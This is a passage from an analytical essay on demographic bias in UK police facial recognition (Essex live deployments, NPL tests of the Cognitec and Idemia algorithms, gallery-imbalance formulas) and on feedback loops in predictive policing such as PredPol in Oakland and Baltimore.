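Essex Police paused deployments after 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts that month and to the Cambridge results. In May 2026 the force replied in *Live Facial Recognition* that the "central national concern" about the technology was false identification, that neither study supported this concern, and that a threshold of 55 was equitable. Deployments had resumed in April, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the system had scanned 353,000 faces since then.

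A false-match rate measures errors among people whom the system should leave alone, so it can't detect unequal treatment of people whom the system should flag. In the example with groups A and B, the search never flags the wrong person, so an audit of false matches would find no errors, even though a burglar from group A is three times as likely to be caught as a burglar from group B. A gap in the TPIR adds to this disparity. If the TPIRs were 55 percent for group A and 45 percent for group B, roughly the Essex gap, the search would identify 165 people from group A and 45 from group B, and the ratio would rise from 3 to 3.7.

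A search that is more likely to identify wanted people of one race can be unfair to them, even if no wanted person has a right to go unnoticed. If a traffic officer stopped only speeding drivers of one race, every ticket would be deserved and the enforcement would still be unfair. Bland was concerned that an offender who walks past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black. The National Physical Laboratory leans toward the view that nobody on the watchlist has a complaint. It focused mainly on passers-by who aren't on the watchlist, because a false alert can send an officer to stop an innocent person.

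Watchlists also include missing and vulnerable people, who may benefit from being found. For them, the Essex gap reverses who is disadvantaged, because a missing white teenager is more likely to be overlooked.

The force also checked its past deployments and saw no sign of a demographic disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. That check doesn't address Bland's concern, because a wanted person whom the software misses produces no alert and never enters the data, which is the selective labels problem again. The force also doesn't normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, saying that it chooses names solely from crime data and intelligence. Without that record, nobody can work out which group's coverage is higher. Two wanted people of different races might have the same TPIR but very different chances of being on the list.

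Lowering the threshold, as the Cambridge report recommended, is only a partial remedy. In the laboratory's data, lowering it from 55 to 45 narrows the gap between Black and white men from about 8 points to 5, but raises the number of false alerts from 7 to 48, and at 50 or below the false alerts fall unequally on different groups. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, told Essex Police that a threshold of 51 would bring 1.7 percent more identifications and 0.23 percent more false alerts. He thought this was not necessarily worthwhile, and the force kept its threshold at 55.

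### The case for wider coverage, and the answer to it

The more people a database covers, the more crimes it helps solve. In *DNA Databases Deter Crime*, Doleac argues that adding felony arrestees and people convicted of misdemeanours to DNA databases would probably greatly improve public safety. She considers the loss of privacy very small, because a profile is only a string of numbers that identifies someone, much like a Social Security number.

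The group with the most records also benefits, because people often commit crimes against others who live near them. Suppose 80 percent of the offenders in each group choose victims from their own group, and the rest choose from the other. The search then solves 247 of the 1,000 crimes against members of group A, and 133 of the 1,000 against members of group B. If the police deleted records until group A's coverage fell to 20 percent, the search would solve 95 crimes against each group. Victims in both groups would be worse off, and those in group A would lose the most.

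The effect may be weaker for live facial recognition, where a watchlist holds a couple of thousand names for a day. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group opposed to the technology, points to a Cambridge finding that the Essex deployments had no noticeable effect on crime. Arresting people who are already wanted is still useful, but it is a smaller benefit than the one claimed for DNA.

Critics of a skewed database can accept all of this and still point to the offenders it leaves out. In the original example, the search misses 905 of group B's 1,000 offenders, compared with 715 of group A's. No search can identify someone outside the database, however often he offends, so his victims get less protection than the victims of someone with a record.

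Solving more crimes is also not a reason to take the extra records from group A in particular, because adding 10 percentage points of coverage yields about 48 more identifications per 1,000 offenders in either group. The strongest reason for taking them from group A is convenience, since the police are already arresting its members. A wider rule that works through arrests will therefore tend to keep the skew. If it raised coverage from 60 to 80 percent in group A and from 20 to 27 percent in group B, the search would identify 380 of every 1,000 offenders in group A and 128 in group B. Police would solve more crimes in both groups, but the ratio would stay at about three to one and the gap would grow from 190 people to 252. Enrolling everyone would close the gap but would intrude much more on privacy.

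## How the make-up of a database changes who is wrongly flagged

When the police search for someone who isn't in the database, every stored record is a chance for the software to return the wrong person. The software mostly confuses people of the same sex, ethnicity and age, so the groups with the most records provide the most chances for a mistake.

### From one comparison to a whole search

Let *p* be the false match rate and *N* the number of people enrolled, and suppose the person in the probe is not one of them. A single comparison correctly ends without a match with probability 1 − *p*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In every other case the search returns at least one wrong person, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is

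*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With a false match rate (*p*) of one in a million, the chance that a search returns at least one false match (*P*) is 0.1 percent for a watchlist of 1,000 people, 9.5 percent for a gallery of 100,000 and 63 percent for a gallery of a million. While *P* is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, where *N* is the size of the gallery, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles *P*. For the 16 million searchable images on the Police National Database (PND), *P* is almost 100 percent, so a database that large needs a much lower false match rate.

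The formula assumes that any two people are equally easy to confuse. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, dropped that assumption by giving each pairing of groups its own false match rate. Suppose the gallery holds *a* people from group A and *b* people from group B. Let *w* be the false match rate for two people from group A, and *c* the rate for one person from each group. For a probe that shows someone from group A, the FPIR is

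*P*(A) = 1 − (1 − *w*)ᵃ × (1 − *c*)ᵇ

Each further group in the gallery adds another factor of the same kind.

Take a gallery of 100,000 people and software with a false match rate of one in a million within either group and one in ten million across groups. If the gallery is balanced, a search compares the probe with 50,000 people from its own group, which produces 0.05 false matches on average, and with 50,000 people from the other group, which adds 0.005. An average of 0.055 false matches per search means that about 5.4 percent of searches return somebody. Changing the mix changes the result:

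| Gallery (A/B) | FPIR, probe from group A | FPIR, probe from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 75/25 | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 90/10 | 8.7% | 1.9% |

The software is equally accurate for both groups throughout, and a test that compared photographs two at a time would show no bias. But with the 90/10 gallery, a search for someone from group A is 4.6 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for someone from group B. If the police search equal numbers from each group, the overall rate of wrong results is 5.4 percent with the balanced gallery and 5.3 percent with the 90/10 one, so a force that tracks only this rate would miss the change.

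The effect is larger the less often the software confuses people from different groups. If it never confused them, the ratio in the last row would be nearly nine to one, like the ratio in the gallery. If it confused people across groups as often as within them, the make-up of the gallery would not matter.

### The test on the MORPH photographs

Drozdowski and colleagues called this the *watchlist imbalance effect* and tested it on MORPH, a public collection of face photographs first assembled to study ageing. They kept about 13,000 people whose pictures roughly met passport standards, removed twins, duplicates and mislabelled images, and ran searches with ArcFace, an open-source face recognition system. They compared women with men.

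In one-to-one comparisons, ArcFace confused two women almost four times as often as two men, and it confused a woman with a man about a tenth as often as two people of the same sex. With a balanced gallery, searches for women therefore produced more false positives than searches for men. Filling the gallery with women made the gap much wider. Men and women had nearly the same false positive rate when men made up 75 percent of the gallery, and men had the higher rate at 90 percent.

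Under the formula, women and men are wrongly flagged at equal rates when the gallery is about 80 percent male, if two women are four times as easy to confuse as two men and matches between the sexes are rare enough to ignore. Police galleries probably have a higher share of men than that, since men made up 85 percent of the people arrested in the England and Wales figures that the National Physical Laboratory used in its test.

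The predicted rates were somewhat too high, but the predicted ratios between women and men closely matched the measured ones. One likely reason for the excess is that the formula assumes false matches are independent. Some faces resemble many others, so false matches cluster in a few searches, and fewer searches go wrong than the formula predicts. The study covers one algorithm and one collection of good photographs, and divides people only by sex. It is decent evidence for the mechanism and the ratios, but weak evidence for the size of the effect in any police system.

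### Who bears the mistake

When live facial recognition makes a false match, the passer-by is the one harmed, because the alert sends an officer to them. The person whose watchlist photograph triggered the alert may never hear about it. Wilding and Boffey mention Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom facial recognition cameras wrongly identified in London. Officers didn't arrest him, but he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The person stopped is also the one harmed by a false match when an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches a database on the spot, which police call *operator-initiated* facial recognition.

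For these uses the FPIR is the right measure of risk, because each search is of one person whom the police might wrongly stop. At an illustrative false match rate of one in a million, a watchlist of 2,000 names would produce a false alert for about every 500 people who passed the camera. The Essex cameras, which scanned 353,000 faces after April 2026, would have produced about 700 false alerts, but the company reported none in its announcement. Live systems must therefore work at far lower false match rates.

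In a retrospective search, the people at risk are instead those in the gallery, because the software may wrongly name one of them as the unknown offender in the probe image. Alvi Choudhury was in the gallery before his wrongful arrest.

For one enrolled person from group A, the expected number of false matches is

*searches for people from A × w + searches for people from B × c*

The size and make-up of the gallery don't appear in this expression. Adding other people's photographs makes a search more likely to return some wrong person, but no more likely to return any particular wrong person, as long as the software applies a threshold and the candidate list isn't full.

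Return to the 90/10 gallery, and suppose that each group has 500,000 people in the population. The table shows what happens if the police run 2,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery, first split evenly between the groups and then split 1,800 to 200:

| | A, even split | B, even split | A, uneven split | B, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
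| Searches that return a wrong person | 8.7% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| Wrong candidates | 99 | 11 | 164 | 4 |
| Wrong candidates per 100,000 enrolled | 110 | 110 | 182 | 38 |
| Wrong candidates per 100,000 people in the group | 20 | 2.2 | 33 | 0.8 |

With an even split, an enrolled person from either group is equally likely to become a wrong candidate, but group A as a whole supplies nine times as many wrong candidates. A police force could quote the figure per enrolled person and truthfully say it treats everyone in its gallery alike. Whether that is a good defence depends on why group A has nine times the records. If its members commit nine times as many offences, the difference comes from their own conduct, except for the innocent people the police also arrested. If the police patrolled group A's streets more heavily, its members bear a risk that equally guilty people in group B escape,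 and only the figure for the whole group shows this.

When the searches are split unevenly, their skew multiplies the skew in the gallery, and group A now has 43 times as many wrong candidates as group B. A group over-represented among both the stored and the searched photographs is worse off than either skew alone would suggest.

Without a threshold, the software fills the candidate list however poor the matches are. A search for someone from group B then has 50 places to fill and only 10,000 people from group B to choose from, so each of them appears more often. If people of the same group are still ten times as easy to confuse at these lower scores, an enrolled person from group B appears on about three times as many lists as one from group A when the police search for both groups equally. The smaller group is therefore worse off, although an operator may find its weaker matches easier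 to reject.

### The 2025 test of the Police National Database's algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the PND's software, made by the German company Cognitec, isolated the algorithm's contribution. The laboratory filled the gallery with about 30,000 custody images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men. Each of the 401 volunteers therefore had about the same number of lookalikes of their own sex and ethnicity, so differences between these groups can't come from the make-up of the gallery.

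At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04 percent for white volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. The figure for Black volunteers is an average of two very different ones, 9.9 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men. The FPIR for each group was:

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
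| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Wilding and Boffey reported that the system returns false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at certain settings. That ratio is for the 0.80 setting, and it is imprecise. The white figure of 0.04 percent represents about one wrong result in the whole test, so one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio greatly. The figure for Black women comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. The gap itself, however, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

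The ratio also depends on the threshold. It falls to about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, while the gap in percentage points grows from 10 to 35 to 57. Someone can therefore make the software look better or worse by choosing the threshold at which to quote the ratio. The ratio is lower at loose thresholds, even though the software makes far more mistakes for everyone there.

The laboratory also found that the FPIR was 0.1 percent for volunteers aged 42 and over and 5.2 percent for those in their twenties. The algorithm may not be the only cause of this difference, because the laboratory balanced the gallery by sex and ethnicity but left its ages roughly as they are in police custody, where half the people are between 22 and 40. A man of 60 therefore had fewer people near his age to be confused with than a man of 25.

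### What an unbalanced gallery would add

No police force has a gallery with equal numbers of Asian women and white men. The formula roughly estimates how a realistic mix would change the laboratory's figures. The table below starts from the FPIR at a threshold of 0.75 and keeps the gallery at 180,000 images. One column changes the gallery's make-up to match the population of England and Wales, and another to match the roughly 530,000 arrests in the laboratory's figures. The calculation assumes that all false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnicity, which is nearly true in the laboratory's data.

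| Group | Balanced gallery (measured) | Gallery like the population (estimate) | Gallery like the arrests (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 38.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Asian women | 20.9% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Asian men | 15.8% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| Black men | 6.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| White women | 3.2% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| White men | 1.6% | 4.1% | 6.5% |

Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of arrests. Black men are about 2 percent of the population in these figures and 8.6 percent of the arrests, so a gallery built from arrests holds four times as many of them as one that mirrors the population. When the police search an innocent Black man's picture, the same software is therefore four times as likely to return a wrong match from the arrest gallery as from the population-based one.

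For Black women, the make-up of the gallery has the opposite effect. They account for only 1 percent of the arrests, so the algorithm has few of them to confuse, and the rate at which they are wrongly flagged drops below that of white men. An unbalanced gallery can hide an algorithm's bias. The bias remains for the Black women who are enrolled, since each of them is as likely as before to come up when the police search a picture of another Black woman.

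The estimates leave out matches between groups, so they are probably too low for the smallest groups. They are also for a gallery the size of the laboratory's. A gallery of sixteen million images with the same make-up as the arrests would include about 160,000 images of Black women, more than five times as many as in the test, and over 11 million of white men. At any threshold, the PND's real rates are therefore likely to be higher than the laboratory's for all six groups.

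### Whose pictures the police search

The laboratory did not test an unbalanced gallery, but it did change the mix of probes. It counted which groups the top-ranked wrong candidates came from at a threshold of 0.70, first with equal numbers of probes from all six groups and then with the mix of the arrest figures:

| Group | Share of wrong candidates, equal probes | Share of probes, arrest mix | Share of wrong candidates, arrest mix |
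|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

White men went from the smallest share of the wrong candidates to the largest, even though the software and the gallery stayed the same. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than algorithmic bias does.

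That is right about which groups the wrong candidates come from, but the bias still matters. With the arrest mix, white men were 69 percent of the people searched for and 29 percent of the wrong candidates, while Asian men were 7 percent of the people searched for and 27 percent of the wrong candidates. Because the gallery was balanced, the two shares would have been about equal for each group if the software had treated all groups alike. The mix of people searched for mostly determines how many searches could go wrong for each group, and the algorithm determines how many of them do.

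Arrests are a stand-in here for the pictures that police search, and the real mix might differ because it depends on which crimes leave an image and which images officers submit. A shop with good cameras, in an area where the police follow up thefts, sends in more pictures than a shop without good cameras. If its thieves mostly come from one group, innocent people who resemble them and already have a custody photograph face more of the risk of being wrongly flagged.

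### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce these mistakes. Judging by the laboratory's table, a threshold of 0.85 would remove nearly all of them on good photographs, but would miss about 1.6 percent more of the enrolled people than a threshold of 0.80.

The police briefly raised the match threshold in 2024, and the share of searches returning potential matches fell from 56 to 14 percent before the National Police Chiefs' Council reversed the change. According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs had learned that September, from an earlier laboratory review for the Home Office, that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for probes showing women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council's documents say the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational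 effectiveness."

When matches fell, the police could have lost very few correct leads or most of them. Suppose the probes were as clear as the laboratory's photographs and the stricter setting was 0.90. The software would then have found 92 percent of the enrolled people and returned nobody else. Since 14 percent of searches at that setting returned a result, only about 15 percent of searches would have been for someone in the gallery. Roughly three quarters of the searches with a result at the old setting would have returned only wrong people, and the police would have lost very few correct leads by raising the threshold.

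Suppose instead that the probes were mostly blurred stills, that 56 percent of searches were for enrolled people, and that the old setting found them all without a mistake. The stricter setting would then have discarded three quarters of the correct leads. Both cases are extreme. The laboratory's results count against this one, because the software did make mistakes at the lower thresholds, and so does the low yield in Scotland, where 1.5 percent of PND searches produced a lead. But poor images do lower the scores of correct matches, and the police may well have lost a good number of real ones. The forces could have found out by following up a sample of the lost matches, but the figures from the council's documents include no such count.

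In response to the bias, the Home Office says that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. Careful review would catch many of the wrong candidates, but the laboratory's test did not include it, so the figures don't show how many mistakes officers catch or whether they catch them equally well for all groups. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches by November 2025, two months before Thames Valley Police arrested Choudhury.

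Pete Fussey, a professor who has independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, questioned whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias, and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

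Possible matches have since become more common. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a seller of face-comparison software, cites police inspectors' finding that 74 percent of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The inspectors may have counted differently from the council, so the rise from 56 percent does not prove that forces have loosened the threshold further.

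### Would a better algorithm remove the problem?

In the formula, the make-up of the gallery matters only because the false match rate is above zero. If the software never confused two people, a gallery drawn entirely from one neighbourhood would produce no more false matches than a balanced one. Better software might therefore eliminate this problem, even if it did nothing about whom the gallery leaves out.

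The best evidence for this is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The Home Office has chosen software from the French company Idemia for a new national face-matching service, and the laboratory tested it with the same volunteers, 3,513 mated searches and 3,914 non-mated searches as before. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and the highest-scoring wrong match scored 3,051. In this test, any threshold between those two scores finds every enrolled person in every group and returns no strangers.

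When the new software does make mistakes, it spreads them more evenly. At a threshold that gives an overall FPIR of 2 percent, its rate is 3.8 percent for Black women and 1.1 percent for white women. The Cognitec software's rates were 9.9 percent and 0.1 percent at a slightly higher overall FPIR. When Idemia's threshold is lowered until 5 percent of searches return a stranger, the rates are 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women. The laboratory did not find the variation by ethnicity and sex statistically significant at that setting, but the samples were too small to rule out a real difference.

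Even if all the searches were independent, zero wrong matches in 3,914 searches would be consistent with a true FPIR as high as about 0.08 percent. A gallery of 16 million is about 90 times the size of the laboratory's, which would raise that upper limit to nearly 7 percent. The likely figure is much lower. In the laboratory's data, the FPIR falls about tenfold for every 480 points added to the threshold. If that trend continued, a threshold of 3,500 would produce a wrong match in roughly one search in 300 on a gallery of 16 million. This would be far better than the current software, but at 290,000 searches a year it could still mean several hundred wrong results, and the make-up of the gallery would again affect who was wrongly flagged.

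Image quality is a bigger uncertainty. The probe images in this test were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory warns that poorer images can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold. If correct matches from a dim shop camera score 2,500 instead of 5,000, a threshold of 3,500 will miss them, and forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold that they had in 2024. False matches and the gaps between groups return at thresholds below 3,052.

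High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the top-performing system in March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A system can have a disparity like this and still make very few mistakes in total, as the Cognitec figures at strict thresholds show. The disparity would matter more in a very large gallery, where even a tiny false match rate adds up.

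The police could have had better software sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains that the laboratory tested version 5.5, which uses the B12 algorithm, that version 5.9 uses B16, and that Cognitec had completely replaced B12's method of finding faces by B14. The laboratory's results for the PND are therefore weak evidence of what Cognitec's current product can do.

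The replacement algorithm is also late. At the end of 2025, the Home Office expected it to be in operation during 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, describes it as "highly accurate and without bias" and says that forces will be able to roll it out from 2027.

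## How enforcement produces the records that guide later enforcement

Better matching software reduces wrong matches, but an arrest after any match, right or wrong, still creates a record that later searches can use. Researchers have studied this loop most closely in predictive policing, where the records describe places instead of people.

### Drug patrols in Oakland

PredPol was one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software and one of the few to publish its algorithm. The algorithm divides a city into small squares and predicts each square's crime rate for the next day from past incidents alone. It borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each event makes others nearby more likely for a while. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the predicted rate for a square as

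*μ* + the sum, over past incidents there, of *θω*e^(−*ω* × days since the incident)

Here *μ* is the square's background rate, *θ* is the average number of further crimes each incident triggers, and *ω* controls how fast the effect fades. With invented values of 0.2 for *θ* and 0.1 for *ω*, a burglary yesterday adds 0.018 to today's predicted crime count, and one a month ago adds 0.001. Police send extra patrols to the squares with the highest rates.

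The formula uses no personal information, and the company's founders described it as race-neutral, but it counts only recorded incidents. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) repeats a critic's point that seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas crime records depend on where a limited number of officers are.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the consequences of this in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They needed a measure of crime that didn't come from the police, so they chose drug use, which a national health survey asks about. They applied the survey's answers to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics, and estimated the number of drug users in each 150-by-150-metre square.

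Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, roughly in line with population density. But the drug arrests in police records for 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two mostly non-white and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged the squares that already dominated the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. The algorithm reproduced a skew that was already in the records, without any feedback.

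To study feedback, they assumed that extra patrols find extra crime. They raised the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent in every square the algorithm targeted and gave it the enlarged records the next day. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the others, rose further and further above its level in a run without the added crimes. The algorithm increasingly predicted crime where it had already sent the police.

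The 20 percent is an assumption, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its real speed. The assumption also makes the result close to inevitable, because if patrols find more crime and the software can't distinguish more patrolling from more crime, its predictions for patrolled squares must rise. Lum and Isaac treat this as a strength of the experiment in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), arguing that the loop would appear even if their estimates of drug use were wrong and even if the first day's records were perfectly representative.

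The same replies concede that the records included reports that led to no arrest, although the article had suggested they were all arrests. About 65 percent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near the user's home. This helps answer another objection, that people don't always use drugs at home.

PredPol raised a more serious objection. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said that it didn't predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Isaac answers that the company's lobbyist had listed drug crime among its predictions in emails to the San Francisco police, and that he and Lum chose drug crime because survey data existed, not because PredPol's customers forecast it. The news site The Markup (2021) notes that the study ran the published algorithm and didn't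 use predictions that PredPol had issued to a police force.

Police discover most drug possession themselves, while householders report most burglaries, and those reports don't depend on where police patrol. The Oakland simulation can't show whether such reports stop the feedback loop. That would take a model that separates reported incidents from discovered ones.

### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas. An urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for one area and black for the other. Each morning somebody draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer patrols the area of that colour and finds a crime with probability equal to the area's true crime rate. A new ball of that colour goes into the urn only if the officer finds a crime.

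The officer in this model is unbiased and finds crime at the true rate. The only flaw is that the area without the officer can't add a ball.

Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates. The chance that the next new ball is red then equals red's current share of the urn, so on average the share does not change. The long-run share of red is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. A single draw has little effect when the urn starts with many balls, but when it starts with one of each colour, the first few draws have a large effect and every long-run share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

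The two parts of Oakland with the most records had 609 and 379 incidents. Suppose an urn model starts with those counts and assigns an officer to each area with a probability proportional to its records. Even with equal crime rates, the first area's long-run share of patrols averages 61.6 percent, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Patrols stay split at about 62 to 38, when the right split is 50 to 50. New records don't correct the error because the officer collects them in the same proportion. If a fair coin toss decided each morning's patrol, new records would come in evenly and eventually outweigh the old ones.

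The skew in this case persists but doesn't grow. By the time the urn holds ten times as many balls, the gap has widened from 230 records to about 2,300, but the shares haven't changed. A plot of only the number of records would therefore show a growing disparity.

A small difference in crime rates changes the outcome. Suppose the first area has a rate of 10 percent, the second has 11 percent, and each starts with 100 records. The officer visits them equally often at first, so the second area supplies 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4 percent. As its share of the urn rises above half, the officer goes there slightly more often, and its share of new records rises again. This happens at any mix, so even if the second area held only 10 percent of the records, it would supply 10.9 percent of the new ones. Its share can't settle below 100 percent, and Ensign and colleagues prove that with probability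 one, all patrols end up there. The right split, in proportion to crime rates, would send only 52.4 percent of patrols there.

The proof is about the long-run limit, which can be very far away. In an urn that keeps every ball, the odds of a patrol going to the second area rather than the first grow roughly as the tenth root of the number of records in the first. The first area's records would have to multiply a thousandfold before the second got even two thirds of the patrols, which is too slow for any police force to notice.

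Predictive policing software such as PredPol concentrates patrols in one area faster than a model that keeps all its records, because it learns only from recent incidents. Old records hold the split of patrols in place, so discarding them gives the latest patrols more influence. Ensign and colleagues imitated this in a model that represents past records as balls in an urn, removing each ball with a probability of 1 percent a day. They used estimated drug incidents in two parts of Oakland, 3.69 a day in the busier one and 2.82 in the other. Patrols in proportion to incidents would give the busier area 56.7 percent, but over a simulated 1,000 days its share moved toward 100 percent.

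### What reported crimes change

Now let residents report crimes too. Call the weight of discovered incidents in the data *w*d and the weight of reported ones *w*r, with the two adding up to 1. Each area has a discovery rate *d* and a reporting rate *r*, and area B has the higher discovery rate. The share of patrols that goes to area A settles at

*x* = *ν* − √(*ν*² − *w*r*r*A / (*w*d(*d*B − *d*A)))

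where *ν* = ½ + *w*r(*r*A + *r*B) / (2*w*d(*d*B − *d*A)).

The formula gives the split at which new records arrive in the same proportions as those already in the urn. With equal weights and the Oakland rates, and with A as the quieter area, *x* is 40.1 percent, so the busier area gets 59.9 percent.

This split sustains itself. Wherever the officer goes, reports add half of 3.69, or about 1.85 records a day, in the busier area and half of 2.82, or 1.41, in the other. Patrols add another half of 3.69 on the 59.9 percent of days the officer spends in the busier area, which averages 1.11 a day, and another half of 2.82 in the other area on the remaining days, which averages 0.57. The daily totals are about 2.95 and 1.98, so the busier area's share is again 59.9 percent.

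Other weights give very different results:

| Weight of discovered incidents | Patrols sent to the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (the right share) |
| 25% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

A feedback loop that runs away completely when the system learns only from discovered incidents is off by just three points when reports get half the weight. This supports PredPol's argument for leaving out drug crime. A system that learns mainly from reported burglaries belongs near the top of this table, and the Oakland drug simulation belongs near the bottom.

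The table assumes, though, that people in both areas report the same share of crimes. Victims' reports protect against the feedback loop, but differences in reporting rates create another selection effect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only crimes reported by victims. It predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police, regardless of the districts' actual crime rates.

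Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's published model on pairs of Oakland areas. They ran it 300 times for a year each, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days. The predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on the right split between the two areas, even with many reported incidents in the data. The researchers propose a correction that discards some of the discovered incidents.

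### A whole city, and an inspector who stops looking

Semsar and colleagues used a more detailed model than the two-colour urn. They simulated Baltimore for 300 days from January 2019, treating the city's recorded crimes as all the crimes that took place. Each simulated officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime there, so on average one officer detected half the crimes, two detected three quarters and three detected seven eighths. Each morning, software redistributed the officers using the crimes they had detected and, in four of the eight settings, a random 40 percent of crimes, treated as reported by the public. The settings also differed in the number of officers and the type of crime. The researchers compared PredPol's model with *hot spots policing*, the older practice of mapping recent crimes and patrolling where they are densest.

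Patrols became more unequally spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with hot spot maps of the last month's crimes, and in three with maps built on a longer history. The loop can therefore arise without sophisticated software, and using a longer history slowed it, as in the urn. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings and usually the fairest between Black and white neighbourhoods, although its bias tended to grow faster.

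The direction of the drift depended on which records PredPol learned from. It shifted patrols toward Black neighbourhoods when trained on aggravated assaults, but mostly toward white ones when trained on all crimes. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance is already in the data, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine which group will be patrolled more. The study treats Baltimore's records as accurate, so it can't detect a skew that was already in them.

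Feedback can also lead police to neglect a place. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study an inspector who watches a site that switches at random between high and low risk. The inspector learns of offences only while watching, which costs money. They prove that in the long run, an inspector who uses past detections only to decide whether watching is worth the cost today does exactly as well as one who ignores them, though economists would expect the first to do better.

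Data help an inspector only if the inspector keeps watching a little, in order to learn, even when the expected harm is less than the cost of watching. Suppose a site is risky enough that an inspector without data would always watch it. An inspector with data also watches, but grows less worried as quiet weeks pass, and cuts back once the expected harm has fallen to the cost of watching. At that point, watching and not watching cost the same on average, so cutting back saves nothing. If the site isn't risky enough to be worth watching without data, the inspector with data eventually stops too, and then never finds out when the risk returns.

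In an earlier version about police, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) warn in *Predictive Enforcement* that ignoring how patrols generate data may lead to over-policing of traditionally high-crime neighbourhoods.

### From places to people

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described a loop in records of people well before these models. In *Against Prediction* he called it the *ratchet effect*, a "disproportionality that grows over time", as Diggit Magazine quotes him. The disproportionality is between the make-up of offenders and the make-up of people with arrests, convictions or other contacts with the criminal justice system. It grows because the police budget is fixed. Profiling a minority means paying less attention to the majority, whose offenders become less likely to be caught, as Shalizi explains in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book.

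Peter Chow-White and Troy Duster make the milder claim that forensic DNA databases are growing to mirror racial disparities in arrests and imprisonment (reported in Medical Xpress, 2011). A database that mirrors the disparity in arrests is skewed, but the skew grows only if the database itself changes who gets arrested.

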